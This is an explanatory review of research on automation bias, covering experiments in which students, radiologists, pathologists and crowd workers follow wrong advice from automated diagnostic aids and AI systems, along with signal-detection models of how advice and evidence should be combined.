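Manzey and colleagues came across the effect in the first of their two experiments with AutoCAMS, the space-capsule simulation that logs every reading an operator opens. Of the 56 students, 42 had one of three diagnostic aids and 14 diagnosed faults by hand. The experimenters told the aided students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check its diagnoses before ordering a repair. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly over about two hours, then got one wrong.

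Eighteen of the 42 aided students (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis, while only one of the 14 students working by hand misdiagnosed the same fault. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had no such comparison for commission errors, so this experiment gives better evidence that an aid's bad advice causes these errors.

Until then, while the aid was right, the students had opened 93.5% of the readings they needed to verify its diagnoses. Over time, they opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential. They completed slightly less of the necessary checking for the most complex faults (91%) than for the simplest (98%).

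Seven of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had skipped part of the necessary check. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. Overall, students who followed the wrong diagnosis had not checked significantly less than those who caught the aid's mistake. But in the earlier experiment by Bahner and colleagues, students who accepted the false diagnosis had checked much less from the start.

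Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading when the readings contradicted the aid, but those who missed it did not. The two groups had not differed in this way while the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues inferred that the students who missed the error had kept up their routine checks but no longer paid attention to the readings they opened.

The researchers thought it unlikely that these students had misunderstood the readings, since all of them had been thoroughly trained and the readings plainly contradicted the diagnosis. The results from students working by hand support this. One in 14 of them got the fault wrong, and at that rate about three of the 42 aided students would have done so, but 18 did.

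The timing is weaker evidence against the possibility that students noticed the contradiction and dismissed it, because someone who sees an odd flow rate and immediately assumes the aid is right does not need extra time either. Slowing down is a result of noticing a contradiction, so it cannot explain why only some students noticed it.

### Stopping the simulation to ask

In the second experiment, 88 students used only the most automated of the three aids. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, the simulation stopped as soon as the student accepted or rejected it. The students then reported what the aid had proposed, which readings they had opened, and how the critical readings compared with each other.

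Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis. According to the log, six of them had not opened all the readings they needed to check it. The other five had, but four of these could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but it was much lower. The fourth could not recall a critical relation between two readings. Only one student knew of all the contradictory evidence and followed the aid anyway, and he could not give a clear reason. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the necessary readings they had checked.

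The experiment also gave half of the students one wrong diagnosis from the aid at the start of the session, before this failure. Nine of the 44 students without that experience made the commission error (20.4% in the paper's table), compared with two of the 44 who had it (4.5%).

Nearly all of this difference came from students who had seen only five correct diagnoses before the final failure. Six of the 22 who had not seen an earlier failure made the error, compared with none of the 22 who had. After 20 correct diagnoses, three students without an earlier failure and two with one made the error. Among students who had not seen the aid fail before, a longer run of success did not increase errors, although it should have if success gradually makes people check less attentively. But the numbers are very small, and a difference between six people and three could easily be chance.

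During the long run, students who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others. They kept this up even as their trust in the aid slowly recovered. They may have become less attentive to the readings they opened, which might explain why they made almost as many errors as the other group. With five errors between the two groups, however, this is only a possibility.

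### Three sources of commission error

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick proposed that people make commission errors because they do not look for other evidence, or because they discount it in favour of the aid. Manzey and colleagues later added a third cause, inattentive processing, in which the operator looks at the contradictory reading without taking it in.

Someone who looks at the data without processing it does not fit neatly into either the weak or the strong form of automation bias that Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish. She has consulted the contrary evidence but does not know that it is contrary. Her behavior is also hard to explain on the effort account, because she makes the effort to open the readings and gets almost nothing from them. In the checking rule, her inattention lowers d, the chance that a check reveals the error, while c falls only by the effort she saves by not thinking.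 She might still open the readings because doing so takes little effort, or because the experimenters told her to.

If so, telling people to check may achieve little. In another flight-simulator experiment in Skitka's report, students who had the usual training made an average of 3.84 commission errors out of a possible six. Students who learned that they *must* verify every directive made 3.31, which was not a reliable improvement, and showing the word "Verify" with each directive did not help either. Students who learned about the errors people tend to make with such aids, and how to avoid them, made 2.59. Those told to verify may have glanced at the gauges without thinking, or they may have ignored the instruction; the experiment did not record where they looked.

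Discounting accounted for only one error in the second AutoCAMS experiment, and Skitka found little sign of it in three studies with written scenarios. In the first of these studies, 70 students imagined that they were flying a twin-engine airliner. The computer reported a fire in one engine, while the gauges showed that the other was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of this situation, which differed in the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges and in the distance to the nearest airport.

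Skitka scored each choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. Because the reliabilities were balanced, a general tendency to discount the gauges would have produced a clearly positive average. The average was 0.01. In two other studies, it was −0.01 among 69 students who imagined a warning in a car and 0.04 among 61 who imagined one at a nuclear power plant. The preference for the aid disappeared once both messages were equally prominent, so Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to check other sources.

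The scenarios cannot show whether people fail to open the evidence or open it without processing it, because participants read what the gauges indicated and answered questions that checked their understanding of the situation. Their choices were also hypothetical, and they were told each source's reliability as a percentage. Pilots do not have such figures in front of them, and might discount a gauge that they would trust if told it was right 90% of the time.

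People also differed in ways the average doesn't show. In the airliner study, many students leaned moderately towards the computer and many others towards the gauges. In the car and power plant studies, students tended to follow whichever source called for action. In the power plant study, the average was 0.36 when the computer recommended a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges indicated that one was needed. In the flight-simulator experiments, the aid's wrong directives called for action, while the gauges usually implied that none was needed. Some commission errors there may therefore reflect a preference for acting, which would lead people to discount the gauges even if they didn't favour machines.

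### Phantom memories

Three of the AutoCAMS students falsely remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have supported the aid's diagnosis. *Automation Bias*, a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that professional pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that were not there when they described how they had made their decisions. Because of such *phantom memories*, pilots can believe they had confirmation when they did not.

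These appear to be the simulated flights that Aviation Today described, in which pilots acted on a false fire message and later called it insufficient. Phantom memory could explain the contradiction, because a pilot who believes he saw a second sign of fire would not think he had relied on the message alone.

But it is unclear when the false memory formed. The message might have made the pilot expect other signs of fire, so that he thought he saw one at the time. Or he might have acted on the message alone and filled in the missing evidence later, when he had to explain himself. He knew that a careful pilot looks for confirmation, and he could have assumed he had done so. In that case, the memory would help explain how people justify following an aid, but not why they follow it.

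Phantom memory also differs from looking-but-not-seeing in that the pilot reports something that wasn't there rather than missing something that was. The two may be related if people fill in what they failed to process with what the aid led them to expect.

### Failed perception or failed memory

Across the two AutoCAMS experiments, 29 students followed a wrong diagnosis, and 16 of them had opened every reading they needed to reject it. This finding comes from the computer's log rather than anyone's memory. Opening the evidence is therefore not enough to prevent this error, and a perfect verification score does not guarantee that someone checked attentively.

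Why these students went wrong is much less certain. The evidence from recall rests on four of the 11 students who made the error in the second experiment. With so few errors, the 95% confidence interval for the share due to looking without processing runs from about 11% to 69%. Discounting, or knowingly disregarding the evidence, accounted for one error. Its interval runs from almost zero to about 41%, so the experiment cannot rule out that discounting is common.

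Recall is also an indirect measure of perception. The students answered immediately after their decision, but a person can read a number, use it and forget it within seconds. A student who had forgotten the nitrogen flow might have guessed that it was normal because she had just accepted a diagnosis that implied it was, or said so to make her decision look reasonable. Or a student might have paid attention to the reading but misread it because she expected it to fit the diagnosis, which would be a failure of perception rather than attention.

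The 77 students who rejected the diagnosis had better recall, but this does not show that the other students' poor memory came from failing to perceive the contradiction. Noticing the contradiction may itself have improved recall. A student who rejects a diagnosis because the nitrogen flow is too low will naturally remember that it was low, and she has probably also spent longer looking at it, as students who caught the error did in the first experiment.

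As a baseline, researchers could measure how well people remember readings after accepting a *correct* diagnosis. If they often forget those too, then forgetting the nitrogen flow is normal and does little to explain why someone made an error. Researchers could also stop the simulation before the decision, at varying intervals after a reading closes, and ask for the value. If people can report it at once but not ten seconds later, they perceived it and then forgot it. People asked before deciding would also have no decision to justify. Asking how sure they are would help separate guesses from misreadings, since people who misread a value should be more confident than people who guess.

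An AutoCAMS student could open a reading and look elsewhere on the screen, so eye tracking would show whether the student looked at the number. The averages that Taib and colleagues reported for mammogram readers cannot show whether a reader looked at a particular tumour. Even a reader who fixated on a tumour for a long time may not have registered it, or may have seen it and decided it was harmless because the AI had not marked it.

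## Anchoring on the suggestion and substituting it for the evidence

After a radiologist has seen what is in the tissue, she still has to judge what it means. The software's answer can distort that judgment through attribute substitution, in which she answers an easier question instead, or through anchoring, in which her own answer shifts towards the software's. Writers on automation bias often merge the two mechanisms, although each should produce a different pattern of error.

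### An easier question or a bad starting point

Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick proposed attribute substitution in 2002 to explain intuitive judgments in general. In one of their examples, researchers asked students how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they had been on in the past month. The answers had little to do with each other unless the question about dates came first, in which case they were closely related. Students who were asked about dates first had apparently judged their love lives and mistaken that for a judgment of their happiness.

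In the same way, a radiologist who goes by whether the software marked the tissue believes she has judged the tissue itself, so she has not decided that checking is too much trouble. Kahneman and Frederick were not writing about machines, though, and researchers designed the experiments below mainly to test anchoring. The evidence on substitution is therefore indirect and comes from the pattern of people's answers.

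In 1974 Amos Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated anchoring with a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. After each spin, they asked people to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 after a 10 and 45 after a 65, although everyone could see that the number was irrelevant. One explanation is that people start from the anchor and adjust, stopping as soon as they reach a plausible value. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a version in which stopping early is a reasonable trade of accuracy for time. Another explanation, *selective accessibility*, is that thinking about the anchor brings to mind mainly the evidence that fits it.

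If people substitute the aid's suggestion for the evidence, their answers should match the aid's exactly, so a group should split into those who give the aid's answer and those who give their own. If people anchor on the suggestion, their answers should fall between the aid's answer and the one they would have given alone. A yes-or-no decision hides this difference, because someone whose estimate has moved only part of the way toward the aid's may still cross the threshold between yes and no.

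Extra time should help people who adjust too little from the suggestion, since they can keep adjusting. It should help less when people have substituted the suggestion for the evidence, unless something makes them notice that they never answered the real question. If anchoring works through selective recall, people might even use the extra time to find more support for the suggestion.

Predictions about confidence are less definite. If people substitute the aid's answer for the evidence, their confidence should depend on how clear that answer is and hardly at all on how strong the evidence is. If they adjust from the aid's answer and stop at the edge of what they find plausible, they have little reason to be very confident. If they instead recall mainly evidence that supports the aid's answer, they should be more confident than the full evidence warrants.

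### The weight of advice

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells. The aid says 60%, and her final answer is 52%. Researchers measure the aid's influence with the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final answer − own estimate) / (advice − own estimate)

Here the weight is (52 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 12/20 = 0.6. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. The weight is negative if she moves away from the advice, and undefined if her initial estimate equals the advice.

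A weight of 0.6 does not show how she arrived at 52. She may have started from the aid's 60 and adjusted too little. Or she may have started from her own 40 and moved up because she knows the aid usually counts cells better than she does, in which case going more than halfway is sensible. Any influence from the wheel of fortune was a bias because the wheel was plainly uninformative, but an aid's answer normally carries some information, so a person should move towards it to some extent.

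*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites 0.5 as a generally rational weight for well-meant advice that is independent of one's own estimate, and about 0.3 as the average weight people give it. By that benchmark, which suits an adviser about as accurate as the person, people usually give advice too little weight. An automated aid may be much more or much less accurate than its user, so 0.5 may not be the right weight for its advice.

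Averages are also ambiguous. Ten pathologists might all start at 40 and see the same advice of 60. If six change their answer to 60 and four stay at 40, the mean answer is 52 and the mean weight on the advice is 0.6, although nobody gave an answer in between. Substitution predicts this split, which is visible only in the individual answers.

To distinguish anchoring from sensible averaging, an experiment has to change people's starting point without changing the information they get. An obvious way to do this is to vary the order in which they see the two sources, because someone who combines the sources well should reach the same answer whichever she sees first.

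### Wrong advice before or after a verdict

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) varied the order in a simulated legal task. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read three criminal cases, each with seven testimonies that pointed towards either guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the testimonies in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

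One group saw the AI's rating first and had to confirm or modify it, then gave their own verdict with the rating no longer on the screen. The other group gave their own verdict first, then confirmed or modified the AI's rating. Both groups rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low.

In the third case, 66.2% of those who judged before seeing the wrong rating gave the verdict that the testimonies supported, compared with 36.8% of those who judged after seeing it. This large gap shows that wrong advice can damage a later judgment even when it is no longer in view. But only one group had seen the advice when making these judgments, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of order. The decisions each group made with the AI's rating in view are a better test of that effect. Of those who had judged first, 43.2% were right, compared with 34.2% of the others, a difference that could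 easily be due to chance.

Judging first gave little protection. People who judged first gave 49 correct verdicts out of 74 before seeing the wrong rating and only 32 afterward.

However, only 25 of the 150 participants endorsed the AI's wrong rating. Another 58 gave the right one, so the remaining 67 must have chosen "medium". Substitution should have led people to confirm the AI's rating, so it can explain at most about a sixth of the decisions. The "medium" answers look more like anchoring, but they could equally come from people who gave some weight to both sources. Some participants were also unsure before seeing any advice, since a third of those who judged first failed to give the right verdict.

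In a second experiment, 260 people judged nine cases on a scale from 0 to 100, and the AI's rating was wrong in three of them. When the testimonies pointed to innocence but the AI suggested guilt, the average verdict was 28.2 among people who had already seen the rating and 18.1 among those who had not. When the testimonies pointed to guilt but the AI suggested innocence, the averages were 70.8 and 79.8. Seeing the rating first therefore shifted the average verdict 9 or 10 points towards the AI, much less than if people had adopted its answer.

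In the innocent cases, verdicts varied more among people who had seen the wrong rating, with a standard deviation of 22.5 compared with 15.2. The averages again don't show whether most of these people moved a little or a minority moved a long way. Order again made no difference to the decisions people made with the rating in view. Among those who saw the rating first, 29.5% were right on all three cases where it was wrong, compared with 31.3% of those who judged first.

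### Radiologists and a red triangle

Veterinary radiologists showed a clearer effect of order. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 of them to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. An AI gave each finding a confidence score and marked it with a red triangle if the score was at least 60%. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis for every finding, then saw the output and could revise their diagnoses.

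Radiologists' final diagnoses matched the AI on 91% of findings when they saw its output from the start and on 89% when they saw it later. Most findings were absent and nobody reported them, which left little room for a difference. Of the findings the AI flagged, radiologists reported 71% when they saw its output from the start and 65% when they saw it later.

The cut-off at 60% provides a better test. A radiologist who averages sensibly should treat a score of 61% almost the same as one of 59%, since the triangle adds no information to the score beside it. Yet radiologists who saw the output from the start reported 48% of findings with scores just above the cut-off and only 20% of those just below it. Radiologists who diagnosed first reported 40% and 25%.

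The second group changed only 70 of its 10,560 diagnoses after seeing the AI, so most of its jump must reflect real differences between the findings on either side of the line. In the researchers' statistical model, the jump is 24 percentage points for the first group and 11 for the second. The 13-point difference is a rough estimate of the triangle's own effect on radiologists who saw it from the start.

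This is some of the best evidence that people respond to an aid's answer beyond the information it carries, but it does not show which mechanism is responsible. "Is there a triangle?" is the kind of easy question that attribute substitution requires, but a triangle could also serve as an anchor, or draw a radiologist's attention and lead to a closer look at that part of the image.

The effect was almost absent for findings that needed immediate care. Radiologists reported 67% of these flagged findings when they saw the AI first and 65% when they did not. For the other flagged findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists put more effort into the critical findings. However, they made this comparison after seeing the results, and it needs repeating because the study had so few participants.

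Confidence also matched the AI's output more closely in the group that saw it from the start. When these radiologists reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 11% of the time, compared with 6% in the other group. When they and the AI both reported a finding, they wanted one 1% of the time, compared with 3%. They seem to have been more confident when the AI's output agreed with their reading and less confident when it didn't, which is reasonable if the AI is informative. The rates varied so much between individuals that these differences between the groups are only suggestive.

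### Does extra time loosen the anchor?

If people adjust too little because adjusting takes time, more time should move them further from a wrong suggestion. Rastogi and colleagues tested this with 47 online workers, who predicted whether students would pass or fail a class from ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures. After 15 practice cases with feedback, they made 36 predictions with an AI's answer on the screen. The researchers had told them the AI was 85% accurate. Each participant completed four blocks in random order, with a limit of 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case.

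In eight cases, the researchers reversed the AI's correct answer. Participants disagreed with these wrong answers 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. On the other cases, they disagreed only about 10% of the time with either time limit, so the extra time did not simply make them more inclined to disagree.

The result fits insufficient adjustment, but it has a simpler explanation. Ten seconds is not long to read and combine ten facts. Someone who has read only half of them has less evidence of her own, so it is sensible for her to rely on an AI she believes is 85% accurate. To rule this out, the experiment needed a group who made the same predictions without the AI at each time limit. Participants could also predict only pass or fail, so their answers could not show partial adjustment.

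A second experiment, with 479 people, did include a group without the AI. The researchers withheld three of the ten facts from the AI, so that participants had information that the AI did not. They gave some participants 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high, while others had about 18 seconds for every case.

In cases where the AI was wrong and had low confidence, people working alone for 25 seconds were right 61.8% of the time. Those who also saw the AI's answer were right only 37.5% of the time in the same 25 seconds, hardly better than the 36.4% for those who had 18 seconds. When the researchers also told participants whether the AI's confidence was low or high, accuracy rose to 43.8%.

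Time alone was therefore a weak remedy. People improved when they also had a reason to doubt the AI, but no group received the confidence label without the change in timing, so the label might have worked by itself. Another result directly contradicts the idea that people with less time stay closer to the anchor. When the AI was confident, people who had only 10 seconds agreed with it less often (84%) than people who had 18 seconds (88.1%). Rastogi and colleagues suspect that the participants with 10 seconds had come to distrust the AI because they had extra time only for its least certain answers.

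Part of the difficulty is that Rastogi and colleagues measure anchoring by the rate of agreement with the AI, based on a model in which an anchored person gives the AI's answer too much weight. But a person who overestimates the AI would also give its answer too much weight, even without starting from that answer and adjusting too little. The participants had been told that the AI was 85% accurate, but the answers they saw in the test of the first experiment were right only 58.3% of the time.

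### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

Percentage estimates can show partial movement towards advice. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts did so again at least two weeks later with predictions from a working AI. Half of the estimates in each round had a 10-second countdown. The AI reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

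The researchers measured automation bias and anchoring separately. For automation bias, they used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum a sample needs for a certain kind of DNA test. They counted cases in which the expert's unaided estimate was on the right side of the threshold, the AI's estimate was on the wrong side, and the expert's aided estimate was also on the wrong side. This happened in 38 of the 560 aided estimates, or about 7%. In 29 other cases, the AI moved an expert's estimate from the wrong side to the right one. On this measure, the AI therefore caused slightly more errors than it corrected, even though it reduced the average error.

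The 7% is a share of all aided estimates, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the risk for an expert who was right and saw a wrong prediction must have been higher.

To measure anchoring, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted the expert's final estimate from their first estimate and the AI's prediction. The first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction 0.44. With the countdown, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48, compared with 0.57 and 0.41 without it. There were 19 cases of automation bias in each condition. The average error in those cases was larger with the countdown (27.8 points compared with 19.4), but the errors varied so widely that the difference may be chance.

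These are two measures of the same movement more than tests of two mechanisms. An expert who first says 20%, sees a suggestion of 36% and answers 28% has moved halfway to the suggestion and crossed the 25% threshold. If 20% was right, she counts as a case of automation bias. An expert who goes from 60% to 50% after seeing 40% has also moved halfway, but she doesn't count because all three numbers are above the threshold.

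A more serious problem is that nobody estimated the images twice without the AI. Experts' estimates of the same image vary from one look to the next. Suppose the true share is 50%, and an expert who first said 40% would have said 48% on a second look even without the AI. If the AI says 60%, the formula gives her a weight of 8/20 = 0.4, although she ignored the AI's estimate. This variation probably produced part of the 0.44 and some of the threshold crossings.

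The adjusted weight that the researchers used to study individual differences is even more prone to this problem because it ignores the direction of the change. If an expert goes from 40% to 35% after seeing the AI's estimate of 60%, the ordinary weight is −0.25, but the adjusted weight is 5/(25 + 5), or about 0.17, which counts as reliance on the AI.

The experts gave the AI's prediction a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate and 0.30 when it was further away, so they were not following it blindly. Looking at the image again would produce some of this difference, but we would also expect it if the experts could partly tell good predictions from bad ones. The display showed which cells the AI had detected, so they could check its work against the image.

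On the adjusted measure, experts relied less on the AI if they were more experienced, and slightly less if they had been confident in their first estimate. They relied on it more when they were confident in their aided estimate. Rosbach and colleagues describe this last link as confidence increasing dependence. It is at least as likely that dependence increases confidence, since an expert whose answer ends up close to the AI's will feel that the AI has confirmed her judgment.

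### Labels suggested by language models

Researchers now often use language models to label texts and ask people to review the labels. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this practice in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* by asking 410 online workers to label excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston. In the main experiment, which used 200 excerpts about health and vaccination, workers could apply any of 20 labels, such as mistrust or wanting to get back to normal. Some also saw labels suggested by OpenAI's GPT-4.

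Five people read each excerpt. When they had not seen GPT-4's labels, 40% of those labels were chosen by a majority of the readers. When they had seen them, the figure was between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented the suggestions. One label, for people who based their decisions on data, was applied to 4 excerpts without the suggestions and 19 with them.

Reviewers took longer when they saw suggestions from GPT-4, averaging between 66 and 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 seconds without suggestions, partly because they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. If they had only asked themselves what the model had suggested, they should have saved a good deal of time. Reviewers who saw suggestions also felt more confident and were no more likely to fail the questions that checked their basic understanding. These results count against the idea that reviewers entirely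 substituted the suggestion for the evidence, and are consistent with reviewers reading the excerpt with the suggestion in mind and finding reasons for it.

It is less clear that they were wrong to do so. The labels were matters of interpretation, and someone choosing among 20 of them can easily overlook one that fits. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which describes a project to label speakers' personal attributes in several languages, reports that a model identified labels that people had missed, and a reviewer who accepts such a suggestion learns from it. For example, an Italian speaker's remark that a dish did not look vegetarian suggested that the speaker was vegetarian.

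The suggestions still distort the evaluation if researchers grade the model against the reviewed labels. On a common accuracy score that runs from 0 to 1, GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people working alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The usual precaution, described in *WhoSaidIt*, is to show annotators the model's labels only after they have made their own first judgment.

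### Commitment to one's own answer

Recording an answer before seeing the aid's advice may replace one bias with another. People who have recorded an answer have a reason to defend it, so if they then ignore the aid, they may be anchored on their own judgment. Fogliato and colleagues cite research showing that people find it hard to reverse decisions because they have already invested effort, dislike having been wrong, and prefer evidence that supports what they already think. People also regret reversing a decision more than keeping it, even when the reversal improves the outcome. Dzindolet's students, who preferred their own record to the aid's when its advice came last, may have been reluctant to change their answers for similar reasons.

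Judging first may do more than remove an anchor; it may also make people less willing to accept the aid's good advice. The radiologists who diagnosed first revised only 5% of the diagnoses on which they and the AI disagreed, although the AI was more accurate than they were. On the findings with the clearest right answers, they were more accurate than the other group when the AI was wrong (66% compared with 62%) but less accurate when it was right (94% compared with 96%). These differences are small, but they look like a general resistance to the AI. The radiologists who diagnosed first also found the AI less useful, and reopening 33 finished diagnoses is tedious, so they may have kept their answers as much to save time as to defend their opinions.

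The people who judged criminal cases before seeing the AI's rating showed no such resistance, and many of them abandoned a correct verdict. Their lack of expertise could explain the contrast with the radiologists, but so could the procedures, which both favored the answer that took no further action. The radiologists' own diagnoses stood unless they changed them. In the legal task, the AI's rating stood unless participants modified it, even if they had just given a different verdict.

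Commitment may also have affected the other half of the legal experiment, in which people saw the AI's rating first and had to confirm or modify it before giving their own verdict. On the misleading case, 34.2% were right when they confirmed or modified the rating, and 36.8% were right in their own verdict. They may have been repeating the answer they had just recorded. If so, the rating's lasting influence came partly from their wish to be consistent.

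The same problem affects the weight of advice, since people usually give their own estimate immediately before they see the advice. The typical weight of 0.3 may be low because people anchor on their own estimates. The pathologists, who had two weeks to forget theirs, gave the AI a weight of 0.44, but the two figures come from different tasks and advisers.

Researchers could separate the explanations by comparing people who record an answer before seeing the advice with people who only study the evidence first. If commitment makes people resist advice, those who only studied the evidence should resist it less. If an early look at the evidence is enough to prevent anchoring, the two groups should do equally well when the aid is wrong. Another group should judge twice without advice, to show how much people change their minds on their own.

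## Models of how advice and evidence are combined

To judge whether someone has moved too far towards an aid's answer, researchers need to know how far she would have moved if she had combined it perfectly with her own evidence. They can calculate this for yes-or-no decisions using signal detection theory. The theory predicts that even a perfect user of an aid will often miss targets that she would have found alone, so these misses are not enough to show automation bias.

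### Sensitivity and the response criterion

Suppose the radiologist places every image on a scale of suspiciousness. Images with a tumour look more suspicious on average, but some healthy images look more suspicious than some with tumours. Signal detection theory represents her impressions as two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for each kind of image. Her *sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations. At 0 she cannot tell the two kinds apart, and at 5 she would hardly ever confuse them.

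Because the curves overlap, she has to choose how suspicious an image must look before she reports a tumour. This cut-off is her *response criterion*. A *hit* is a tumour she reports, and a *false alarm* is a healthy image in which she reports one. Lowering the criterion produces more of both, so a high hit rate alone does not show skill, since she could catch every tumour by reporting one in every image.

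Researchers estimate sensitivity and bias from the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 77% becomes about 0.75. The bias measure c is 0 when the criterion lies halfway between the two curves, positive when a reader demands stronger evidence than that, and negative when a reader accepts weaker evidence.

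The best criterion depends on the odds and the stakes. An ideal observer reports a target when the evidence is at least β times likelier with a target than without one, where

β = (chance of no target / chance of a target) × (loss from a false alarm / loss from a miss)

Robinson and Sorkin proposed the *contingent criterion* model in 1985. In this model, the aid's answer comes first and changes the odds that a target is present. The person sets her criterion accordingly, so she accepts weaker evidence of a target after the aid reports one and requires stronger evidence after it reports none.

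### A worked example

Suppose the radiologist's sensitivity is 1.5, half of the images contain a target, and misses and false alarms are equally bad. When she works alone, β is 1 and her best criterion lies halfway between the curves. She finds 77% of the targets and raises false alarms on 23% of the other images.

She then gets an aid with 90% hits and 10% false alarms, whose errors are independent of hers. In 1,000 images, it marks 450 of the 500 targets. The unmarked images include the other 50 targets and 450 images without a target. The odds against a target on an unmarked image are therefore 9 to 1, and β rises to 9. Her criterion moves up by ln(9)/1.5, or 1.46 standard deviations, and only 24% of the targets on unmarked images look suspicious enough to pass it. On marked images the odds are reversed, and her criterion moves down by the same amount.

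| | Working alone | Always following the aid | Ideal use of the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found, of the 450 the aid marks | 348 | 450 | 444 |
| Targets found, of the 50 the aid misses | 39 | 0 | 12 |
| False alarms, of the 50 target-free images it marks | 11 | 50 | 38 |
| False alarms, of the 450 target-free images it leaves unmarked | 102 | 0 | 6 |
| Correct decisions | 77% | 90% | 91% |

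The ideal user finds 12 of the 50 targets that the aid missed, whereas she would have found 39 alone. The 27 additional misses are omission errors. She also follows 38 of the aid's 50 false marks, but without the aid she would have raised false alarms on only 11 of those images. She could recover the 27 targets by judging unmarked images with the criterion she uses alone, but she would then raise 96 more false alarms.

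Omission errors can therefore arise without laziness, awe of machines or inattention. This user examines every image fully and knows exactly how often the aid errs. Under Mosier and Skitka's definition she is not biased, because she has not replaced her own search with the aid's cue. Yet comparing her aided and unaided performance on those 50 targets would show a large automation bias. Moray and Inagaki's objection, that missed failures do not prove poor monitoring, applies to how people weigh evidence as well as to where they look.

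The argument holds only when the evidence is ambiguous. An ideal user with a sensitivity of 0.5 would find almost none of the targets that this aid missed, but one with a sensitivity of 5 would find 98% of them. The gauges in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's simulator were easy to read, so a sensible change of criterion does not plausibly explain the students' errors.

Higher stakes reduce these errors but don't eliminate them. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, β on an unmarked image returns to 1, and the radiologist finds 77% of the tumours that the aid missed. With the same stakes but no aid, she would have found 99% of them. These figures also depend on her errors being independent of the aid's. If the aid mostly missed tumours that were faint to her eye too, she would have missed many of them even without it.

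### A higher bar for unmarked cases

The 2009 paper by Alberdi and colleagues contains a causal graph of how an alerting tool might lead people to miss targets. Two of the three conjectured causes closest to the miss are reduced search, in which the reader does not examine all the data, and what the researchers call explicit diagnostic misuse. Under the prescribed procedure for the mammography software, a reader who had already decided to recall a patient was not supposed to change her mind because the software had left the film unmarked. A reader who did so could at least recognise that she had broken the rule.

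The remaining cause, a *raised diagnostic threshold*, is harder to notice. A reader working alone might recall a patient for a moderately suspicious shadow. With the software, she requires a stronger sign before recalling a patient whose film it has not marked. She might provisionally decide against a recall and wait to see whether the software marks the film. She never reverses a decision, so she may not realise her standard has changed.

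The graph includes a rational route to this change that differs slightly from the worked example. A sensitive tool leads readers to recall more patients, including more healthy ones. A screening programme can follow up only a limited number, so readers compensate by requiring stronger evidence before they recall patients the tool has not marked. Alberdi and colleagues point out that readers may overcompensate. Even if they don't, they will miss some cancers they would have found without the tool, although they will miss fewer overall. The tool then transfers risk from some patients to others, and if it is worse at detecting tumours in a certain age group, patients in that group may be worse off than before.

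Many designers would ask readers to record a provisional decision before seeing the marks, to keep them from searching less. That may achieve little if the main cause is instead a raised threshold, and it may take up time the readers needed for searching.

Alberdi and colleagues call the graph incomplete and offer it mainly as an aid to designers. It is hard to test as an explanation because almost any omission error fits one of its paths and the arrows have no assigned strengths. The raised threshold also does not explain all of their data, since mammography readers using the software recalled fewer patients even when it had marked the films.

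### How real users compare with the ideal

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, compared real users with the ideal in three experiments with 113 adults. Participants judged whether an image of blue and orange dots was mostly blue or mostly orange. Each dot had a 52% chance of being the dominant colour. A simulated aid gave its answer before each image appeared, and participants knew that it was right 93% of the time. After each image, they learned whether their own answer was right. Bartlett and McCarley excluded five participants who performed close to chance without the aid.

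Participants were right about 84% of the time alone and about 90% with the aid. They would have done better still by copying all of the aid's answers.

The researchers treated orange as the target and estimated participants' criterion, c, after each kind of advice. The average c was 0.60 after the aid answered "blue" and −0.54 after it answered "orange", while the ideal values were 1.19 and −1.19. Participants had moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. With a sensitivity of about 2, roughly their unaided average, they would find about two-thirds of the orange images that the aid called blue, while an ideal user would find about 42%. Participants relied on the aid too little in this task, and they made fewer omission errors than the ideal user but more errors overall.

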